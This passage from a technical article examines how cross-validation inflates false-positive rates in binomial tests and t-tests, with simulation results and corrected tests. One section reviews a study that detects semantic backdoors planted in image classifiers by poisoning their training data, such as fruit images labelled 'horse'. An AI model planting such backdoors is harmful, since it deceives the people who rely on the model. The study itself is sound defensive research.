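Where the first-order part dominates, O'Connell and Speiser's conclusions differ sharply from the table above. In their analysis, the number of folds hardly matters, and neither does repetition, because it removes only a small remainder due to the random splitting. They also argue that leave-one-out generally has the lowest variance of any K-fold design, contrary to its reputation.

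On pure noise with two equally likely classes, all three first-order terms are zero. Averaged over training sets, every case has a 50% chance of a correct prediction whatever its features and label, as long as the classifier treats the two labels alike, so σ_V² is zero. No training case can change the expected accuracy either, because that is 50% for every possible classifier. This makes σ_T² and γ₀ zero too. The entire variance then comes from joint effects, which the first-order conclusions assume to be negligible. (With unequal classes σ_V² is usually not zero, since a classifier that favours the larger class is right more often on cases from that class.)

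The exact formula still holds, and agrees with the covariance calculation. For one run, the part of the series that describes how training cases affect each separate prediction adds up to the binomial variance, and the part that describes two cases affecting each other's predictions adds up to the E[bᵢⱼbⱼᵢ] terms. In their supplement, O'Connell and Speiser give a similar example for nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They show that the joint effects contribute a variance of at least (4σ⁴/n²)(n + 2E[M]), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome and M is the number of mutual pairs. Since 2E[M] = qn, this bound contains the same factor of 1 + q. They include the example to show that the first-order part does not always dominate.

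O'Connell and Speiser's case for leave-one-out requires that the variance left after unlimited repetition does not increase with the size of the training set. They consider an increase mathematically possible but "counterintuitive" for a well-behaved learning method. On shuffled labels, however, the linear classifier does show this increase, with the ratio rising from 0.65 for 2-fold to 1.64 for leave-one-out. Their advice may be reasonable for estimating the accuracy of a classifier that works, but it can't be expected to give the narrowest null distribution.

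### Accuracies far below 50%

The false-positive rate depends on the shape of the distribution of accuracy as well as its variance, and that distribution can be lopsided. A clear example is a rule that ignores the features and always predicts the more common class in the training set. Suppose a researcher tests it with leave-one-out on 40 people whose labels are coin flips. If one class is larger, it remains the more common class whoever is left out, so the rule gets everyone in that class right and scores above 50%. If the classes are equal, leaving out any person puts that person's class in the minority, so the rule gets all 40 people wrong.

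The two classes are equal in size in 12.5% of such cohorts, so accuracy is 0% in one cohort out of eight and above 50% in the rest. Average accuracy is still exactly 50%, but the variance is about six times the binomial variance, mostly because of the cohorts with 0% accuracy. The false-positive rate only doubles, from 4.0% to 8.1%, because the 26 correct predictions needed for significance can now come from either class.

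Less artificial classifiers show the same pattern. In *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) studied linear classifiers on small samples with weak effects, which are typical of neuroscience. The distribution of accuracies was asymmetric. Some were considerably below chance, but the most common were above it, so too many results looked better than guessing.

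*Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* traces this to a constraint on averages, which Etzel (2016) illustrates in a blog post of the same title, using 12 cases per class and one feature. Each of three folds leaves out four cases per class and trains on eight. Suppose the two classes have the same average over the whole data set. If class A's average is 0.1 higher than class B's among the training cases, it must be 0.2 lower among the test cases, because 8 × 0.1 = 4 × 0.2. The classifier learns that A is higher, but A is lower in the test cases. In one fold of Etzel's example, where the true class averages differ only slightly, the classifier gets one of eight test cases right. The problem arises in every fold, so averaging over the folds does not remove it. If the classes happen to differ clearly in the whole data set, the difference usually has the same direction in the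 training and test cases, and the accuracy is above 50%.

Etzel accepted this explanation for accuracies below chance but thought a null distribution should be roughly normal, and suspected that the odd shapes in the paper came from the way Jamalabadi and colleagues had permuted the labels. Correct shuffling can produce either shape. With one feature, a single chance difference between the classes affects every prediction at once, which produces the long lower tail. With many independent features, chance differences largely average out and the distribution is closer to normal. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a lopsided histogram alone that the shuffling was wrong.

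Fixed class counts push the centre of the distribution below 50% too. In the study with 20 patients and 20 controls, each patient has 19 other patients and 20 controls as possible neighbours. Under leave-one-out, the nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore right with probability 19/39, or 48.7%. With n cases in two equal classes, its expected accuracy on shuffled labels is

(n/2 − 1)/(n − 1),

which is 47.4% for 20 cases and 49.5% for 100. The shift partly offsets the wider spread. For 100 cases, it lowers the false-positive rate of the binomial test from about 9% to about 8%. The majority rule is much worse off, since equal classes are now certain and it scores 0% every time.

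*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe’er and Korem, 2024) shows that leaving out a case always shifts the class balance of the training set away from that case's class. The average training label therefore has a perfect negative correlation with the held-out label. The paper's dummy model, which ignores the features and outputs the negative of the average training label, separates the classes perfectly on any data, including random numbers.

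Real classifiers tend to make the opposite error because their predictions lean towards the average of their training labels. Austin and colleagues tested three classifiers on random data and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random case from one class scores higher than a random case from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged 0.23 under leave-one-out, while random forests and a five-nearest-neighbour classifier each averaged 0.48. Models whose predictions stayed closer to the training average fell further below chance.

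The same bias makes useful classifiers look worse than they are. On 49 public data sets, correcting it raised the median area for logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In two published medical analyses that Austin and colleagues repeated, the area rose much less, from 0.692 to 0.697 for predicting preterm birth and from 0.817 to 0.833 for predicting side effects of a cancer treatment.

Folds with identical class proportions remove the bias. The 5-fold design with four patients and four controls per fold has none, because every classifier trains on 16 of each. This works only if each class divides evenly among the folds. When Austin and colleagues left out five cases at a time from data in which one class made up 10%, the folds could not all have the same proportions, and the area under the ROC curve stayed below 0.45. For leave-one-out, they propose also dropping one random training case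 from the class opposite to the held-out case, which brought logistic regression back to 0.5 on random data. In the study of 40 people, every classifier would then train on 19 patients and 19 controls. Balancing the classes corrects only the centre of the distribution, however. Two people with similar scans still influence each other's predictions, so the spread remains wider than the binomial test assumes.

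## Binomial tests: measured false-positive rates by cohort size, folds and repetitions

The binomial test needs only two numbers: the number of cases, n, and the number of correct held-out predictions, k. For two equally likely classes it has three steps:

1. For every whole number i from k to n, calculate the probability that n fair coins land heads exactly i times. This is n!/(i!(n − i)!) divided by 2ⁿ.
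2. Add up these probabilities to get the p-value.
3. Call the result significant if the p-value is no larger than the nominal level.

Researchers can also work out in advance how many correct predictions they need.

| Cases | Correct needed at the 5% level | Rate with fair coins | Correct needed at the 1% level | Rate with fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 (66.7%) | 4.9% | 22 (73.3%) | 0.8% |
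| 50 | 32 (64%) | 3.2% | 34 (68%) | 0.8% |
| 100 | 59 (59%) | 4.4% | 63 (63%) | 0.6% |

Many studies, like Combrisson and Jerbi, get their threshold from the MATLAB function binoinv. The number of correct classifications must exceed the value it returns, as *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* (2025) correctly states. For 80 cases the function returns 47 (58.75%), so significance requires at least 48 correct. *From pronounced to imagined* (2025), a study of decoding words from brain waves, gives 58.75% as its threshold.

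### Measured rates on random data

Noirhomme and colleagues measured the binomial test's false-positive rate on cross-validated accuracy. For each cross-validation design and cohort size, they generated 10,000 data sets in which all features and labels were random zeros and ones. Their classifier was linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes by a weighted sum of the features. They ran every design except leave-one-out ten times, with new folds each time, and compared the average accuracy with the binomial threshold for n cases. The table shows how often the result was significant at the 5% level.

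| Design | Binomial, 100 cases, 40 features | Binomial, 50 cases, 20 features | Binomial, 30 cases, 10 features | Permutation test, all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8% | 10% | 9% | 4% |
| 10-fold, ten repetitions | 7% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 5-fold, ten repetitions | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 2-fold, ten repetitions | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

At the 1% significance level, the binomial test's false-positive rates were 3% for leave-one-out, 2% for 10-fold, 1% for 5-fold and 0% for 2-fold, at every cohort size. With 10,000 data sets per setting, most of the uncertainty in these rates comes from rounding to whole percentages.

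The linear classifier of the previous section gives similar numbers. For 100 cases, its variance formula implies false-positive rates of about 9% for leave-one-out and, with ten repetitions, about 6%, 5% and 2% for 10, 5 and 2 folds. The measured rate for 2-fold cross-validation is even lower, probably because linear discriminant analysis is very unstable with 40 features and only 50 training cases, so repetition averages out more variance.

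The permutation test's false-positive rate stayed at or just below 5% throughout. It was slightly lower under leave-one-out, probably because of ties, which are rarer when accuracy is averaged over ten runs.

In the same paper, Noirhomme and colleagues also separated the two effects that distort the binomial test. They generated a second, independent set of cases for each data set, trained on folds from the first set as usual, and tested on folds from the second, so that no test case was ever used for training. This removed the mutual influence between cases, which had made the distribution of accuracies too wide. With leave-one-out, the accuracies now followed the binomial distribution. With repeated 10-, 5- and 2-fold designs, their distribution was narrower than the binomial because of the repetition.

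### What the simulations show about each design choice

The leave-one-out false-positive rate goes from 8% to 10% to 9% as the cohort shrinks. These figures do not isolate the effect of cohort size, because the number of features and the threshold also changed. Noirhomme and colleagues set the threshold with an approximate formula, which gives 62%, or 31 correct, for 50 cases. Fifty fair coin flips give at least 31 heads 5.9% of the time, so the false-positive rate would have exceeded 5% for that cohort even without cross-validation. For 30 and 100 cases, the approximate threshold at the 5% level agrees with the exact one.

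A normal approximation can be used to estimate the variance that would produce each measured rate, allowing for the different thresholds. This variance is about 1.5 times the binomial variance for all three cohorts. At that variance, the exact threshold of 32 would have given a rate of 6% to 7% for 50 cases instead of 10%. The peak at 50 cases therefore seems to come from the threshold, and there is no sign in these simulations that the problem shrinks between 30 and 100 cases.

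There is also no good reason to expect the excess false positives to disappear in larger cohorts. Combrisson and Jerbi cite a 1995 proof by Kohavi that cross-validated accuracy is binomial if the classifier is stable, meaning that its predictions stay the same when one fold is left out of the training data. Noirhomme and colleagues doubt that this holds in small data sets and don't say how large a data set would have to be. On shuffled labels, however, a larger cohort may not help, because the simple linear classifier's accuracy has 1.64 times the binomial variance at any cohort size.

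**Folds.** The large increase in false positives with more folds in the table comes mostly from folds and repetition together. Leave-one-out was run once and every other design ten times, and repetition narrows the distribution most when there are few folds. When Noirhomme and colleagues ran each design only once, on 100 cases, all four distributions were wider than binomial, and leave-one-out was the widest. In single runs on Combrisson and Jerbi's random data, leave-one-out also varied more than 5 or 10 folds, especially with linear discriminant analysis, while 5 and 10 folds varied about equally.

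Repeating cross-validation lowers the false-positive rate if the binomial test's n stays at the number of cases. Noirhomme and colleagues found that going from 10 to 20 repetitions changed the distribution only slightly. This fits the variance formula, in which 10 repetitions remove 90% of the variance that repetition can remove and 20 remove 95%.

Combrisson and Jerbi concluded instead that 5 or 20 repetitions make a negligible difference. The two findings can be reconciled. For the linear classifier with 10 folds, 20 repetitions reduce the standard deviation of the accuracy by only about a tenth. This change is hard to see in a plot based on 100 data sets per cohort size, but it lowers the false-positive rate from about 9% to about 6% because the rate depends on the tail of the distribution.

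The classifier and the number of features can matter as much as cohort size, folds or repetitions. In another experiment, Noirhomme and colleagues kept the cohort at 100 cases, used leave-one-out, and switched to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with the widest possible gap.

| Features | Significant at the 5% level | Significant at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13% | 7% |
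| 100 | 7% | 3% |
| 400 | 8% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 2% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 1% |

With 40 features, changing only the classifier raised the false-positive rate from 8% to 13%, a bigger difference than that between leave-one-out and repeated 10-fold. In the row for 4,000 features, the binomial test looks correct at the 5% level but gives about twice as many false positives as it should at the 1% level, so checking only one level could mislead an auditor. On the same kinds of data, the permutation test's rates were 4% to 5% at the 5% level and 1% at the 1% level, though each row used only 1,000 data sets.

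Noirhomme and colleagues suggest that a classifier with many features tends to pick ones that fit the training data but not the test data, which makes high accuracies less likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because on random data a feature's fit never carries over to the test cases, and the average accuracy is 50% however many features there are. Having many features isn't enough to narrow the distribution of accuracies either, because the simple linear classifier has a false-positive rate of about 9% under leave-one-out when features far outnumber cases. The drop to 2% probably depends on details of the support vector machine or the simulated data that the experiment did not vary. A researcher with 10,000 features should therefore not assume that the binomial test is conservative.

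### Counting repetitions as extra trials

So far, n has been the number of cases. If a researcher instead counts every prediction from every repetition, repetition raises the false-positive rate rather than lowering it.

In *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, Schreiber and Krekelberg simulated brain scans in which 15 blocks of one task alternated with 15 blocks of another, with signals unrelated to the task. Each of the 15 folds left out one block of each task, and its score was the share of the 16 left-out time points predicted correctly. A binomial test that treated the folds as 15 independent trials gave no significant results in 1,000 data sets. When they tested each block ten times, each time paired with a different block of the other task, and counted 150 trials, 16% of the data sets were significant.

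The thresholds explain both results. If the binomial test treats 15 fold scores as coin tosses, it requires 12 heads, or 80%, for significance at the 5% level. Each fold score is an average over 16 predictions, so it varies much less than a coin toss, and an overall accuracy of 80% is very unlikely when labels are shuffled. With 150 tosses, the test requires only 86 heads, or 57.3%. Testing the blocks again lowered the threshold by more than 20 percentage points without adding any new scans.

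A standard deviation of about 7.4 percentage points would account for both the 0% and the 16%. That is the spread of about 46 independent tosses, so neither 15 nor 150 was the right number. The right number depends on the classifier and on how strongly neighbouring time points resemble each other, so it isn't known in advance. Schreiber and Krekelberg also found that the false-positive rate kept rising with the number of repetitions. As repetitions increase, the test's threshold approaches 50% accuracy. About half of all null data sets exceed that level, so the false-positive rate of this one-sided test would also approach 50%.

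The same mistake would be serious in an ordinary patient study. Ten repetitions of 10-fold cross-validation on 100 people produce 1,000 predictions, and a binomial test with n = 1,000 is significant at 527 correct. For the linear classifier, about 32% of null studies would have an average accuracy of at least 52.7%. Keeping n at 100 lowers the false-positive rate to about 6%.

*A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding* (2026) avoids this mistake. It decodes three classes of speech from brain recordings with 5-fold cross-validation, sets n to each participant's number of trials, usually 300, and states that repeated partitions are not additional independent observations. Chance accuracy is one third, and the significance threshold for 300 trials is 115 correct, or 38.3%. Participants' accuracies ranged from 63% to 73%. Predictions from cross-validation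 are still not independent, but the excess variance in the simulations above is far too small to explain these accuracies.

A significance threshold can also be too strict. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task* compares the average accuracy across participants with a threshold based on the number of classified trials. That threshold is too strict if the number covers only one participant's trials, because an average over many participants varies less than one participant's accuracy.

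### Wide error bars are a separate problem

Warnings about small cohorts often confuse how widely accuracy varies by chance with whether a test allows for that variation. Combrisson and Jerbi's finding that classifiers can reach 70% on random data concerns only how widely accuracy varies. Their smallest simulated cohorts had 24 cases, and 24 fair coin tosses give at least 17 heads, or 70.8%, with probability 3.2%. About three in 100 random data sets should therefore reach that accuracy even if the predictions were independent. The binomial test already allows for this, since it requires at least 17 correct predictions out of 24 for significance at the 5% level. An accuracy of 70% is misleading only if a researcher compares it with 50% without doing a test.

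Combrisson and Jerbi compared the binomial test's thresholds with thresholds from 10,000 label permutations. They found the two reasonably close, with the permutation thresholds slightly stricter in small samples. But similar thresholds can have different false-positive rates. Suppose the true variance for 100 cases is 1.5 times the binomial variance, as in the leave-one-out simulations. The correct threshold at the 1% level would then be 65% instead of 63%, and a test that used 63% would have a false-positive rate of about 2%, three times the rate under the binomial distribution. Combrisson and Jerbi warn that the differences could matter in samples below about 100, and suggest checking the binomial threshold against permutations on part of the data.

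Varoquaux's error bars of about 10 points for 100 samples show how far a reported accuracy may be from the true accuracy when there is a real effect, so they are not false-positive rates either. In the simulation, the classes differed enough for the classifier to reach 75% accuracy, and Varoquaux compared each cross-validated accuracy with the same classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new cases. Using the 10 points in a test against 50% would be wrong, because with a real effect the accuracy also varies for reasons that do not exist on shuffled labels, such as some training sets producing better classifiers than others.

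Error bars can be large even without cross-validation. In a public competition to predict schizophrenia from brain scans, Varoquaux found that the same method's scores on two separate test sets, of 30 and 28 people, often differed by around 15 points. A valid test raises the accuracy needed for significance but cannot make such estimates more precise.

### Where the binomial test is valid

The binomial test remains valid for a single split into training and test sets, and for new cases collected after training. The study of pain images uses the binomial threshold for such external validation data, which is sound as long as the trials are independent. Its stated reason is that permutation tests take more computing time and give comparable results, but this would not justify using the binomial test on cross-validated accuracies.

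But a single split wastes data. *How to Use Independent Validation in Python* (von Oertzen, Diemerling and von Oertzen, 2026) describes a way to test almost every case and still get a binomial distribution. The researcher trains on a few cases, predicts the next one, records whether the prediction was right, and only then adds that case to the training set, repeating this until no cases are left. By the covariance formula from the previous section, this removes the excess variance, because a later case cannot influence an earlier prediction.

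However, the early predictions come from classifiers trained on very little data. The method therefore tends to underestimate accuracy on small data sets, which makes real effects harder to detect. Von Oertzen and colleagues try to correct the estimate by modelling how accuracy rises with training-set size, but the correction does not give the early classifiers any more information.

They also write that cross-validation increases the variance and so inflates the binomial test's false-positive rate. This is true of the single runs in Noirhomme and colleagues' main simulations, but ten repetitions of 2-fold cross-validation brought the rate down to 1% or less.

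### A test on 28 AI models

In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) applied the binomial test to a study whose cases were AI models instead of people. A semantic backdoor is a hidden behaviour built into an image classifier by adding unrelated pictures to its training data, such as fruit labelled "horse". The researchers trained 14 clean models and 14 with a backdoor, and tested whether they could tell the two groups apart.

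Their detector scores each model by its median distance from the clean models, where distance measures how differently two models respond to the same images. It classifies a model as poisoned if the score is above a threshold. The researchers used leave-one-out, setting the threshold for each model on the other 27. Their binomial test gives p = 0.044 for 19 correct out of 28, and they treat 19 or more correct as statistically significant.

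This design gave the widest distributions in the simulations above. If the variance were 1.5 times the binomial variance, as it was for linear discriminant analysis, a threshold of 19 correct would have a false-positive rate of about 8%. If the variance were as large as it was for the support vector machine with 40 features, the rate would be about 13%, and significance at the 5% level would require 22 correct. These figures are a rough guide, because a detector with one score and one threshold may have a lopsided distribution, like the one-feature classifiers in the previous section.

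Berta and colleagues tried five sets of test images, five distance measures and four ways of combining the distances, or 100 combinations for each group of models. If the detector did not work at all, we would expect four or five of those combinations to reach 19 correct even if its guesses behaved like fair coin flips.

None of this undermines the main result. The best settings classified 26 to 28 of the 28 models correctly, and even with the support vector machine's variance, 26 or more correct would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. A permutation test could replace these rough figures with little extra computation. Once the distances between all pairs of models are known, each shuffle of the labels only requires recalculating the medians and thresholds, not retraining any models.

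Another experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. It used 180 models to set the threshold and 50 others, half of them poisoned, to test it. The best version of the detector classified about 43 of the 50 correctly. Because none of the test models had helped to set the threshold, a binomial test is appropriate here, and it gives a p-value of about one in ten million.

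## T-tests on fold scores: why repetition drives false positives towards 100%

The binomial test calculates the variance of accuracy from a formula, whereas a t-test estimates it from the scatter of the fold scores. The t-test still can't detect any extra variance that cross-validation causes, because fold scores from the same cohort tend to be too high or too low together, and an error they all share does not increase their scatter.

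To test a classifier against chance, the researcher subtracts 50% from each fold score. To compare two models, the researcher trains both on the same folds and subtracts one model's score from the other's. Either way, the result is a list of J numbers with average D̄ and sample variance S², and the test statistic is

t = D̄ / √(S²/J).

The p-value comes from Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

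In the study of 40 people, the five fold scores were 62.5%, 50%, 75%, 50% and 62.5%. Their average is 60% and their standard deviation 10.5 points, so t = 2.14 and the one-sided p-value is 0.0497. The result is just significant, although the same 24 correct labels gave p = 0.134 in the binomial test. Part of the gap between the two p-values is due to chance, because the five scores happen to lie closer together than expected. With eight fair coin tosses per fold, their standard deviation would be 17.7 points. Student's t-distribution accounts for chance variation in the standard deviation, but not for correlation between the scores.

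### The inflation factor

Suppose every score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation r. The average of J scores then has variance σ²(1 + (J − 1)r)/J, which is larger than σ²/J because the shared part of the error does not average out. The sample variance S² underestimates σ² on average. Its expected value is σ²(1 − r), because an error common to all scores cancels when the average is subtracted from each.

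The t-test uses S²/J as the variance of the average. Dividing the true variance by the expected value of S²/J and taking the square root shows that t is too large by the factor

√((1 + (J − 1)r)/(1 − r)).

If the scores are normally distributed, t divided by this factor follows Student's distribution exactly, so the false-positive rate is easy to calculate. The table gives the results for 10-fold cross-validation with r = 0.1 and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

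| Repetitions | Scores (J) | Inflation factor | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 20 | 1.8 | 26% |
| 5 | 50 | 2.6 | 44% |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 | 57% |
| 30 | 300 | 5.9 | 74% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10.6 | 85% |

Repeated cross-validation has two correlations, one between folds of the same run and one between folds of different runs, so a single r is a simplification. The cohort size does not appear in the factor, so a larger cohort helps only if it lowers r.

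The false-positive rate keeps climbing because averaging over many splits removes only the variation due to the split. The variation between data sets, which Baygin and colleagues treat separately, remains. After a few hundred repetitions, the average difference between two models settles at a value specific to that cohort, perhaps 0.8 points in favour of model A. In a finite cohort this value is almost never exactly zero, even if the models are equally good. The t-test's standard error, √(S²/J), shrinks towards zero as repetitions are added, so even a 0.8-point difference eventually becomes significant.

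The false-positive rate of a two-sided test therefore approaches 100%. For a one-sided test it approaches about 50%, as it does for the binomial test that counts every repetition as new trials. Repeating cross-validation still gives a better estimate than a single split. The false positives come from counting 300 scores as 300 independent observations.

### Simulations with two noisy copies

Zeng and colleagues measured these rates with the two-copy audit described earlier, starting each time from a sample of a large data set. They used the same folds for both copies and tested both models on the original labels, so any significant difference was a false positive.

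The samples came from four data sets: handwritten digits, brain volumes for predicting age, maps for predicting forest type, and networks of biochemical reactions. Sample sizes were 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, except that the digits had no samples of 100 and the brain data none of 2,000. Combining these with ten noise levels and three ways of choosing the algorithm's settings gave 420 scenarios, most of which had 100 non-overlapping samples.

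The paired t-test had an average false-positive rate of about 19% with one run of 10-fold cross-validation. The rate rose to 77% with 30 repetitions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, did no better because it also treats the differences as independent.

Under the inflation formula, an average false-positive rate of 19% with 10 scores implies a correlation between scores of about 0.13, and so does an average of 77% with 300 scores. The correlation surely differed between scenarios, so the match is only approximate, but it suggests that one modest correlation is enough to explain both rates.

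Zeng and colleagues also counted the scenarios in which the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate lay entirely above 5%. These made up about 64% of scenarios with one run and all of them with 30 repetitions. With 100 samples, a scenario is counted only if at least ten results are significant. A test with a true false-positive rate of 5% would reach that threshold in about 3% of scenarios, and one with a true rate of 8% in only about a quarter, so the count misses many cases of mild inflation.

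### Tests on single cases

Some researchers don't average within folds and instead enter every case into the test separately. With 1,000 cases, one run of 10-fold cross-validation then gives 1,000 differences instead of 10. On the biochemical data, this raised the t-test's false-positive rate from 24% to 38% for one run and from 81% to 84% for 30 repetitions.

Cases in the same fold share a pair of trained models. If model A happened to train better than model B, it has an advantage on every case in that fold, so the differences between the models' scores are correlated within folds as well as between them. An above-chance test on shuffled labels does not have this source of correlation, because every trained classifier has an expected accuracy of 50%.

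DeLong's test compares two models by the area under the ROC curve and also works on individual cases. On the forest data, Zeng and colleagues found that its false-positive rate was 21% for one run and 77% for 30 repetitions. The t-test on fold averages had rates of 13% and 72%.

McNemar's test uses only the cases that exactly one of the models gets right. If model A alone is right on a cases and model B alone on b cases, the statistic is

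(|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With a = 18 and b = 7 the statistic is 4.0, so p = 0.046. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, lists this test for comparing two finished predictors on a common test set. There the models are fixed and the cases are independent. Pooled predictions from cross-validation come from K different pairs of models, and each case has helped to train most of them. A researcher who wants to know which learning algorithm is better also has to allow for the choice of training set, for which Williams points to a t-test that includes a correlation.

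### When a positive result may be true

In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* (2025), Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues varied the number of folds from 2 to 50 and the number of repetitions from 1 to 10. They used brain scans to classify Alzheimer's disease (444 people), autism (600) and children's sex (1,000). For each comparison, they drew one random vector. In every fold, they trained a logistic regression and made two models from it, one by adding the vector to its weights and the other by subtracting it. They ran 100 comparisons for each combination of folds and repetitions, and called the share in which the two models differed significantly the positive rate.

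For the sex classification, increasing repetitions from 1 to 10 raised the ordinary t-test's positive rate by 49 percentage points, averaged over the different numbers of folds. Increasing the number of folds from 2 to 50 raised it by 7 points.

However, these positive rates are not false-positive rates, because each comparison uses the same vector in all folds and repetitions. Suppose there are two features, and two classes are normally distributed around opposite points on the first feature's axis, with equal and independent variation in both features. Suppose also that training finds the ideal weights, (1, 0), which classify 80% of new cases correctly. Adding the vector (0.5, 0.5) gives one model weights of (1.5, 0.5) and an accuracy of 78.8%, while subtracting it gives the other weights of (0.5, −0.5) and an accuracy of 72.4%. The first model really is better, so a significant result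 in its favour is correct.

The opposite vector would reverse the advantage, so neither model is favoured on average over all vectors. But each comparison uses only one vector, and a new cohort would show the same winner. Zeng and colleagues' noise is different because it is specific to the cases. A new cohort has new labelling errors, so any advantage in one cohort is sampling error that a valid test should allow for.

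The steep rise with repetition is still evidence against the ordinary t-test, because repeating cross-validation adds no people and a valid test would gain only a little power from a steadier average. The results are weaker evidence against the corrected t-test described below. Jafrasteh and colleagues found that its positive rate also tended to be highest with many folds and repetitions, and concluded that the correction does not solve the problem. But a valid test might also detect a real difference more often under those conditions, because more folds give larger training sets and more repetitions reduce the noise from the splits.

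They recommend McNemar's or DeLong's test when only one data set is available, because both tests' positive rates depended less on the number of folds. But a steady rate can still be wrong, as shown by the 21% that Zeng and colleagues measured for DeLong's test.

A second experiment compared five ordinary classifiers, such as random forests and support vector machines, using four tests and 25 combinations of folds and repetitions, or 100 analyses for each pair of classifiers. On the Alzheimer's data, the average accuracies all lay between 78% and 80%, but some combinations still gave significant differences. On the sex data, every pair differed significantly in at least one analysis, but none did in all 100. The experiment shows how much freedom a researcher has to find a significant result by choosing the test, folds and repetitions. It doesn't measure how often such a result is false, because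 nobody knows which of the differences are real.

### Why one run cannot reveal the correlation

One run of cross-validation does not contain enough information to estimate r, so we cannot correct t by dividing it by the inflation factor. There are three unknowns (the true mean, the variance σ² and the correlation r), but normally distributed scores provide only two useful summaries, their average and their sample variance.

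Suppose ten fold differences have a sample variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10 points. If the differences are independent with σ² = 100, the standard error of their average is 3.2 points. But they could also have σ² = 125 and r = 0.2. The expected sample variance would still be 125 × 0.8 = 100, but the standard error would be 5.9 points. We cannot tell from the ten differences alone which case is correct.

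Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved more generally that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of K-fold cross-validation for every possible distribution of the data. Their theorem does not rule out estimators that work under extra assumptions.

Running more repetitions does not avoid Bengio and Grandvalet's result. They analysed the errors on single cases in one run, which have one covariance within a fold and another between folds. Zeng and colleagues point out that fold scores from repeated cross-validation have the same structure, with one covariance within a repetition and another between repetitions. A valid test therefore has to assume something about the correlation or split the data differently.

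### The corrected t-test

In 1999, Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, pointed out that most tests then in use ignored the variability due to the choice of training set, and proposed new variance estimates. The corrected t-test that came out of this work assumes that r equals the share of cases in the test set. With N₁ training cases and N₂ test cases per split, the statistic is

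t = D̄ / √((1/J + N₂/N₁) S²),

again with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The formula follows from the inflation factor. The true variance of the average, divided by the expected value of S², is 1/J + r/(1 − r), and setting r = N₂/(N₁ + N₂) turns the second term into N₂/N₁.

Suppose two models differ by 3 points on average in ten repetitions of 10-fold cross-validation on 100 patients, and the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. The two tests give very different results:

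- **Ordinary t-test.** The standard error is 10/√100 = 1 point, so t = 3.0 and p = 0.003.
- **Corrected t-test.** The standard error is 10 × √(1/100 + 10/90) = 3.5 points, so t = 0.86 and p = 0.39.

With unlimited repetitions, the ordinary standard error would fall to zero. The corrected one would stop at 10 × √(10/90) = 3.3 points.

The correction needs no extra computation, but it assumes that the correlation between scores equals the test share. If the true correlation is higher, the false-positive rate is inflated, and if it is lower, the test loses power. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, the rate was clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with 5-fold cross-validation and in 44% with 10-fold. A correlation of 0.13 instead of the assumed 0.10 would explain the 44% fairly well. With 300 scores, it gives a false-positive rate of about 9%, and with 100 samples that inflation would be detected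 about 40% of the time.

The assumption does not always fail. When Zeng and colleagues simulated equal models in a different way, the corrected test kept its error rate. In their main simulations, each case keeps the same labelling errors in every fold and repetition. That may make the scores more strongly correlated than in a comparison of two models trained on the same correct labels.

The correction also fails if the researcher averages the folds of each repetition before doing the test. Thirty repetitions of 10-fold cross-validation then give 30 averages. If each pair of fold scores has a correlation of 0.1, each pair of averages has a correlation of 0.53, but the formula still uses 0.1, so the false-positive rate would be about 47%. The test has to be run on all 300 fold differences instead.

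### The 5×2 test

Dietterich's 5×2 test from 1998 avoids averaging correlated scores. The researcher splits the cohort into random halves five times. Each time, both models train on one half and are tested on the other, and then the halves swap roles. The two differences in accuracy from split r are Aᵣ and Bᵣ, and their variance is sᵣ² = (Aᵣ − Bᵣ)²/2. The statistic is

t = A₁ / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5),

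with 5 degrees of freedom.

The numerator contains only one difference, A₁, so little correlation can build up. The estimated variance is still too small if the two halves give correlated results, but the inflation factor is only 1/√(1 − r), or 1.12 for a correlation of 0.2. Zeng and colleagues found that the test kept its false-positive rate at 5%.

The test loses power because only one of the ten differences contributes to the estimated effect. The choice of that difference is also arbitrary. Suppose the first split gives differences of 6 and 2 points, and the square root in the formula is 4 points. Then t is 1.5 or 0.5, depending on which half the researcher called A.

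Alpaydın's F version from 1999, which Williams describes as more robust, uses all ten differences. It divides the sum of their squares by twice the sum of the five variances, and the result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 4.74. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, it controlled its error rate and had more power than the t version. But both versions require training each model on only half the cohort, so a model that needs a lot of data may lose even if it would win when trained on the full cohort.

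The empirical test of differences is even more cautious. Its p-value is twice the share of fold differences with the less common sign, so with 300 differences, a result is significant at the 5% level only if at most seven have that sign. If the differences are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 10 points, their average must be about 20 points to meet this condition, compared with about 7 points for the corrected t-test. The test controlled its false-positive rate in the simulations but had the least power of the valid tests.

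### The split-half test

Zeng and colleagues designed the SHARP test (short for "split-half repeated") to estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. It works as follows:

1. Divide the cohort at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Run K-fold cross-validation for both models within each half.
3. Average the fold differences within each half, which gives one result for A and one for B.
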